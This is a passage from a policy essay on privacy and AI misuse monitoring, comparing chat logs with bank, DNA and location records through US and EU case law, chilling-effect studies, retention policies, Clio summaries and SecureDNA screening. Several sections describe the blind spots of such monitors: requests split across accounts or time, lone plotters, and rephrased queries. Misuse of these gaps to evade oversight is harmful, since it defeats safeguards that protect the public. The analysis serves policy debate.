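|---|---|---|
| Chemical orders | Buyer, product, amount, perhaps a stated use | A trade or a hobby |
| DNA orders | The sequence and the laboratory | Unpublished research or a company's product plans |
| Bank payments | Amount, date and recipient | Religion, politics, illness and relationships |
| Chats with an AI | A question or a draft in the user's own words | All of these, along with plans, doubts and other people's secrets |

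Of the four kinds of record, chemical purchases reveal the least, since most people buy few chemicals and for ordinary reasons. DNA orders mainly reveal trade secrets. Bank records cover most of an adult's life, but an investigator has to guess what the payments were for. Chat histories require less guessing. *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (The Star, 2026) points out that chatbots encourage people to type complete thoughts and follow-up questions, which reveal intentions more clearly than web searches do. Users also write about friends and relatives, who have not agreed to the company's terms.

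Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Of these users, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT.

### Four American cases

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. The Supreme Court has changed its position on how far this protection covers records held by companies.

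In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld the law that makes banks keep copies of cheques and report large cash transactions. It reasoned that a bank's record-keeping is not a government search, because officials still need legal process to see the records. The court did not decide whether the cash reports violated depositors' rights, because the depositors who sued had not shown that they made transactions large enough to be reported. Justice Lewis Powell voted with the majority but warned that much wider reporting would raise difficult constitutional questions.

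Two years later, *United States v. Miller* greatly weakened the legal process as a safeguard. Agents investigating an illegal whisky distillery had subpoenaed Mitch Miller's bank records, and he argued that the subpoenas were defective. The court held that he had no right to object, because he had voluntarily given the information to his banks and taken the risk that they would pass it on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. In 1978 Congress gave bank customers some rights to be notified when the government sought their records and to challenge the request, but it left large exceptions.

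In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court refused to apply the doctrine to 127 days of phone-location records that the FBI had obtained without a warrant. Such records give a detailed picture of someone's life, and phone companies collect them about everyone, so police can trace the past movements of a person whom nobody suspected at the time. The majority distinguished these records from bank records, which the Miller rule still covers.

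The latest case, the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), concerned a search by location. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres. According to the Court, Google first handed over anonymised locations for one hour, then two hours of data for a shorter list, and finally three people's names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

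In June 2026 the court ruled six to three that police had carried out a search when they acquired his data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The court rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count, partly because police could choose any hours they wanted from a complete database. This reasoning matters for any stored record, since an investigator who reads only five of a user's chats may have had thousands to choose from.

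The decision did not ban such searches. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the court left lower courts to decide whether this particular warrant was valid. Macdonald (2026) notes in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* that these warrants reverse the logic of most investigations, and lower courts will now have to decide how much evidence police need before collecting data about everyone nearby.

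Police can also start with a search term and ask a company who used it, before they have a suspect. After a house fire killed five people in Denver in 2020, detectives used a warrant to ask Google who had searched for the address. Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence in 2023 because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not approve the method for future cases. With a similar warrant, police could ask an AI company to identify everyone who had discussed a certain chemical.

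The court in Chatrie compared location histories to emails and documents, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. Chats are much more like emails than like cheques, so police will probably need a warrant to demand them. But the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it doesn't stop a company from linking its own users' chats. This could change if a law required the linking, because a court might then treat the company as the government's agent. American law on child abuse images avoids this problem by requiring companies to report the images they find but not to search for them.

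### European limits

European law restricts companies as well as governments. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may collect personal data only for stated purposes, must not collect more than it needs, and must delete the data once those purposes no longer require it. Data about health, religion or politics needs a stronger justification, and chats often contain such data. The regulation does not forbid monitoring for misuse, but a company has to explain why a less intrusive method would not work.

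A second law, the Digital Services Act, bars governments from requiring online intermediaries to monitor everything their users store or transmit. It is unsettled how far the law covers chatbots, which write their own answers.

The EU's highest court has been stricter about bulk records than the US Supreme Court. In 2014 it struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications, though not their content, for between six months and two years. It has since allowed general retention for a limited time in some situations, such as a serious threat to national security. In 2022 it let governments screen all air passengers' bookings, but allowed them to keep the data for more than six months only where objective evidence connects a passenger with terrorism or serious crime. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change their screening criteria without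 human review.

The air passenger ruling is a useful model for AI monitoring because it separates screening from storage. Under the ruling, a government may briefly check every passenger, but it needs a reason to keep a particular person's data. The end of joint monitoring by Dutch banks shows that companies also need a clear legal basis for pooling data.

### Do people stop asking?

People who think someone is watching may avoid lawful questions, which researchers call a chilling effect. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested for this using 32 months of traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. The period included June 2013, when newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Average monthly views fell by 19%, from about 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million after them.

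Penney then estimated the immediate drop, leaving out the article on Hamas because wars in Gaza had twice sharply increased its readership. Views of the other 47 articles fell by about 24%. Views of all English Wikipedia articles fell by 15% at the same time, so only nine or ten percentage points of the drop might be due to the articles' subject. Monthly views of the 47 articles had been growing before June and declined afterwards.

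When Wikipedia's parent foundation used this research in a lawsuit against the agency, the US government hired a statistician to criticise it. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, objects that 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013, so the revelations could not have started their decline. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a real loss of readers would also produce many early peaks. Two more articles peaked in May, so 37 peaked before the revelations, compared with about 26 if the peaks had fallen at random over the 32 months. The excess fits a real loss of readers, but it does not show that the loss began in June.

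Salzberg's other criticisms are harder to answer. Penney assumes a single change in June 2013 and does not test for changes at other times. A few heavily read articles, such as those on Iran and Pakistan, dominate the total, and both of those were already losing readers in 2012. Data up to 2018 also showed no long-term decline. In *Second Penney Declaration*, Penney (2019) replied that adding up data is standard in studies of this type, which is true, but a few articles still dominate the total. The court dismissed the lawsuit because of state secrets, according to the legal research service Midpage, so the outcome does not show who was right about the statistics. There was probably a short-lived chilling effect, but it has not been shown to be permanent.

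Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of other news. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users a news article on a sensitive subject every three days for six weeks, randomizing each time whether the article mentioned data collection. When it did, people's comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and the odds that they felt comfortable searching for information fell by 13%. But people who happened to get more articles mentioning data collection were not consistently less comfortable than the others.

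A survey experiment in Kazakhstan with 5,025 people (Karpa, 2026) found that a reminder of government surveillance reduced answers to sensitive questions by about three percentage points, while a promise of privacy made no difference. The effect is small, but participants who read the control articles already felt quite strongly watched. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one more reminder, and the effect of living with surveillance could be larger. If AI users react the same way, a company cannot undo the effect of monitoring by promising privacy.

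The evidence on AI users is thinner and comes mainly from interviews and surveys. People who share a chatbot account avoid some subjects or tone down prompts that others might read, according to *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026). One user of an AI romantic partner feared being reported for political complaints, according to *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026). But most participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) took no steps to protect their privacy, and almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them.

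Some of this openness may come from ignorance. The search company DuckDuckGo, which markets its products on privacy, surveyed 1,944 American adults in June 2026. PPC Land reports that 32% of the AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from people close to them. But only 25% of respondents knew that courts or the police might obtain chat records, according to CyberInsider.

None of these studies measures whether people stop asking an AI lawful questions once they learn that it links and reviews them. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that staff review conversations in which users seem to be planning harm, and that it may tell the police. Al-Sibai describes an angry reaction in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. A researcher with OpenAI's traffic data could compare questions on sensitive subjects before and after the disclosure, as Penney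 did with Wikipedia.

### How long AI companies keep conversations

The OpenAI and Google rows below follow the companies' published rules of late 2025, which may have changed in detail.

| | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer accounts | Deleted chats go within 30 days; up to five years for data that users allow for training | Up to two years, and classifier scores up to seven |
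| Claude, business accounts | Deleted chats go within 30 days | The same |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
| Gemini, consumer accounts | 18 months by default | Up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them |

A user who leaves old chats in the sidebar has in effect chosen to have them stored for much longer than the 30 days. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares five chatbots and concludes that the companies' terms reserve broad rights over users' chats that most users will never read about.

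Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store these customers' prompts or answers after the model has responded. A law firm or hospital may need this promise before it can use the model.

A provider that doesn't store conversations can still run a classifier on each exchange as it happens, but it can't compare today's request with last week's. It could store just a suspicion score or a checklist of what the customer has obtained, but either one is still a record about the customer, and a reviewer couldn't check it against the conversation.

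In June 2026 Anthropic decided that this was too risky for its most capable models. It required data to be kept for at least 30 days, partly so that it could detect misuse that is not visible in a single exchange. AWS's documentation says that businesses using the models through Amazon's cloud had to agree to share their data with Anthropic. Anthropic says it logs all human access to the data in a record that reviewers cannot alter, and deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

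Business customers objected to the 30-day data retention requirement. In the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, started by lebovic, one programmer pointed out that an AI agent's traffic can contain practically all the code a company is working on. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement in September. The company announced a system in which customers will hold the records themselves or with a cloud company.

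Leaving the records with the customer could work well when an employee misuses a company's account, because the employer has good reason to help. It works less well if the company itself is the suspect. It also makes it harder to compare one customer's requests with another's, which a monitor needs to do when an attack uses several accounts.

Even a 30-day retention period is too short for linking some requests. The test for model copying described earlier could need nine weeks of evidence, so a provider that deletes everything after 30 days would have to keep a running statistic or give up on detecting slower campaigns.

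### Summaries of groups

Analysts learn less about individuals if they see only descriptions of groups. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The system groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few users, and has a model describe each remaining group. Another model then checks the descriptions for private information. An analyst can see, for example, that many people ask for help with job applications, without reading their conversations.

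Clio has detected distributed intent at least once. In autumn 2024 it revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts' combined activity did, and the company removed them.

To remove them, however, someone had to trace the group back to the accounts, so the privacy of the summaries depends on who may do this and why. The minimum group size is a more basic limit, because it hides a plotter who works alone just as it protects a person with a rare illness. Lowering the minimum would reveal smaller conspiracies but also smaller groups of innocent people. A system like this is much better at detecting spam and large-scale copying than an attack planned by one or two people.

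### Screening orders without reading them

SecureDNA, a free screening service for DNA makers, uses encryption to check an order without learning what is in it. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The supplier's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and converts each piece x into a number H(x).
2. It raises the number to a secret random power r and sends the result, H(x)ʳ, to SecureDNA's key servers.
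3. The servers raise it to their own secret power k and return H(x)ʳᵏ. They never see x.
4. The supplier's computer removes r, which leaves H(x)ᵏ. The system compares this with a list of dangerous sequences that it has disguised with the same k.

Matching pieces of DNA produce the same disguised number, so the system can detect a match without reading the rest of the order. The disguise also hides the list of dangerous sequences from anyone who might misuse it. Several servers each hold part of the key used to disguise the pieces, so no single operator has all of it.

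The encryption hides the order from the screening service but not from the supplier, which has to know the sequence to make the DNA. The method also depends on exact matches. The service can add likely variants to its list in advance, but it can't recognize that an unfamiliar sequence resembles something dangerous. Encryption makes split orders harder to spot too.

This technique is hard to apply to chats. Two people can ask the same question in different words, and their disguised numbers would not match. An AI model also has to process a question to answer it, so the provider's computers handle the text in any case. Encryption could still help two AI companies check whether they have both flagged the same email address without revealing the rest of their users to each other.

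### Deleting early and reading only after a flag

The third approach is to scan every conversation with software, delete most of them soon afterwards, and let staff read one only after it has been flagged. Anthropic does something close to this with its most capable models. Staff read far less, and anyone who breaks in can steal only a month of chats instead of several years' worth.

This approach can miss intent spread over innocent-looking requests, because the provider may delete the requests before flagging any of them. The provider can make the detector more sensitive, but then it keeps more innocent people's conversations for the longer period. In the earlier example of 10 million accounts, the detector would flag about 100,000 innocent people. They would lose most of the protection that the general rule gives everyone else, because of a mistake they will probably never hear about.

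A second automatic check before longer storage would spare most of these users, though it would also miss some plotters.

### Necessity, proportion and later use

Supporters of monitoring argue that a provider can't detect a harmful project split into innocent-looking requests without keeping a record of some of them. They can add that users already let companies store their chats, so monitoring often requires little extra storage, and that a program scanning a conversation intrudes less than a person reading it.

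Civil-liberties advocates can still question whether preventing a particular harm requires linking conversations. Screening orders for synthetic DNA intrudes on far fewer people than searching everyone's chats, though it doesn't cover every route to a biological weapon. Hacking involves no equivalent physical order to screen, and Anthropic's investigators needed to connect many sessions to understand the 2025 campaign. The argument for linking is therefore stronger for hacking than for harms that someone else can stop later. It is weak for minor rule-breaking, which a provider can handle one conversation at a time.

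Whether linking is proportionate depends heavily on how many innocent people's chats staff will read. With the second check in the example, reviewers would open about 600 innocent accounts for each plotter they found. Many people would accept that to prevent a massacre, but few would accept it to catch someone sharing a password. Without the second check, reviewers would open far more innocent accounts, which is hard to defend when the check is automatic and inexpensive and would avoid most of them. A provider that doesn't measure its error rates can't honestly say whether its linking is proportionate.

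The hardest disagreement is about whether records kept for one purpose may later be used for another. Congress passed the bank-reporting law in 1970 mainly to fight tax evasion and organised crime, and added terrorism to its purposes in 2001. Google's users kept location histories as a kind of diary, and police used them to find a robber. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) objects to the newspaper's demand for 20 million private ChatGPT conversations for a copyright lawsuit. Companies also find new uses for the data they hold. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that six leading American developers feed users' inputs back into their models.

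Some of these uses are good, and a security official might reasonably ask why police should ignore evidence that already exists. German law, however, forbids using motorway toll data for anything except tolls. When a lorry driver spent years shooting at other vehicles, police could not consult the toll records and had to set up their own cameras to read number plates. They caught him in 2013. The law kept the toll system from being used to track the public, but it may have left other drivers in danger for longer.

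AI companies can't make a promise as firm as the German law, because a court can order them to hand over any data they hold and new management can rewrite the privacy policy. Deletion is the only protection that doesn't depend on later decisions, and it should cover the conclusions drawn from conversations as well as the conversations. Under its current rules, Anthropic may keep a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven. So for as long as five years after deleting a chat, the company could still have a record that its software flagged the user as suspicious, but not the text that might have shown the flag was a mistake.
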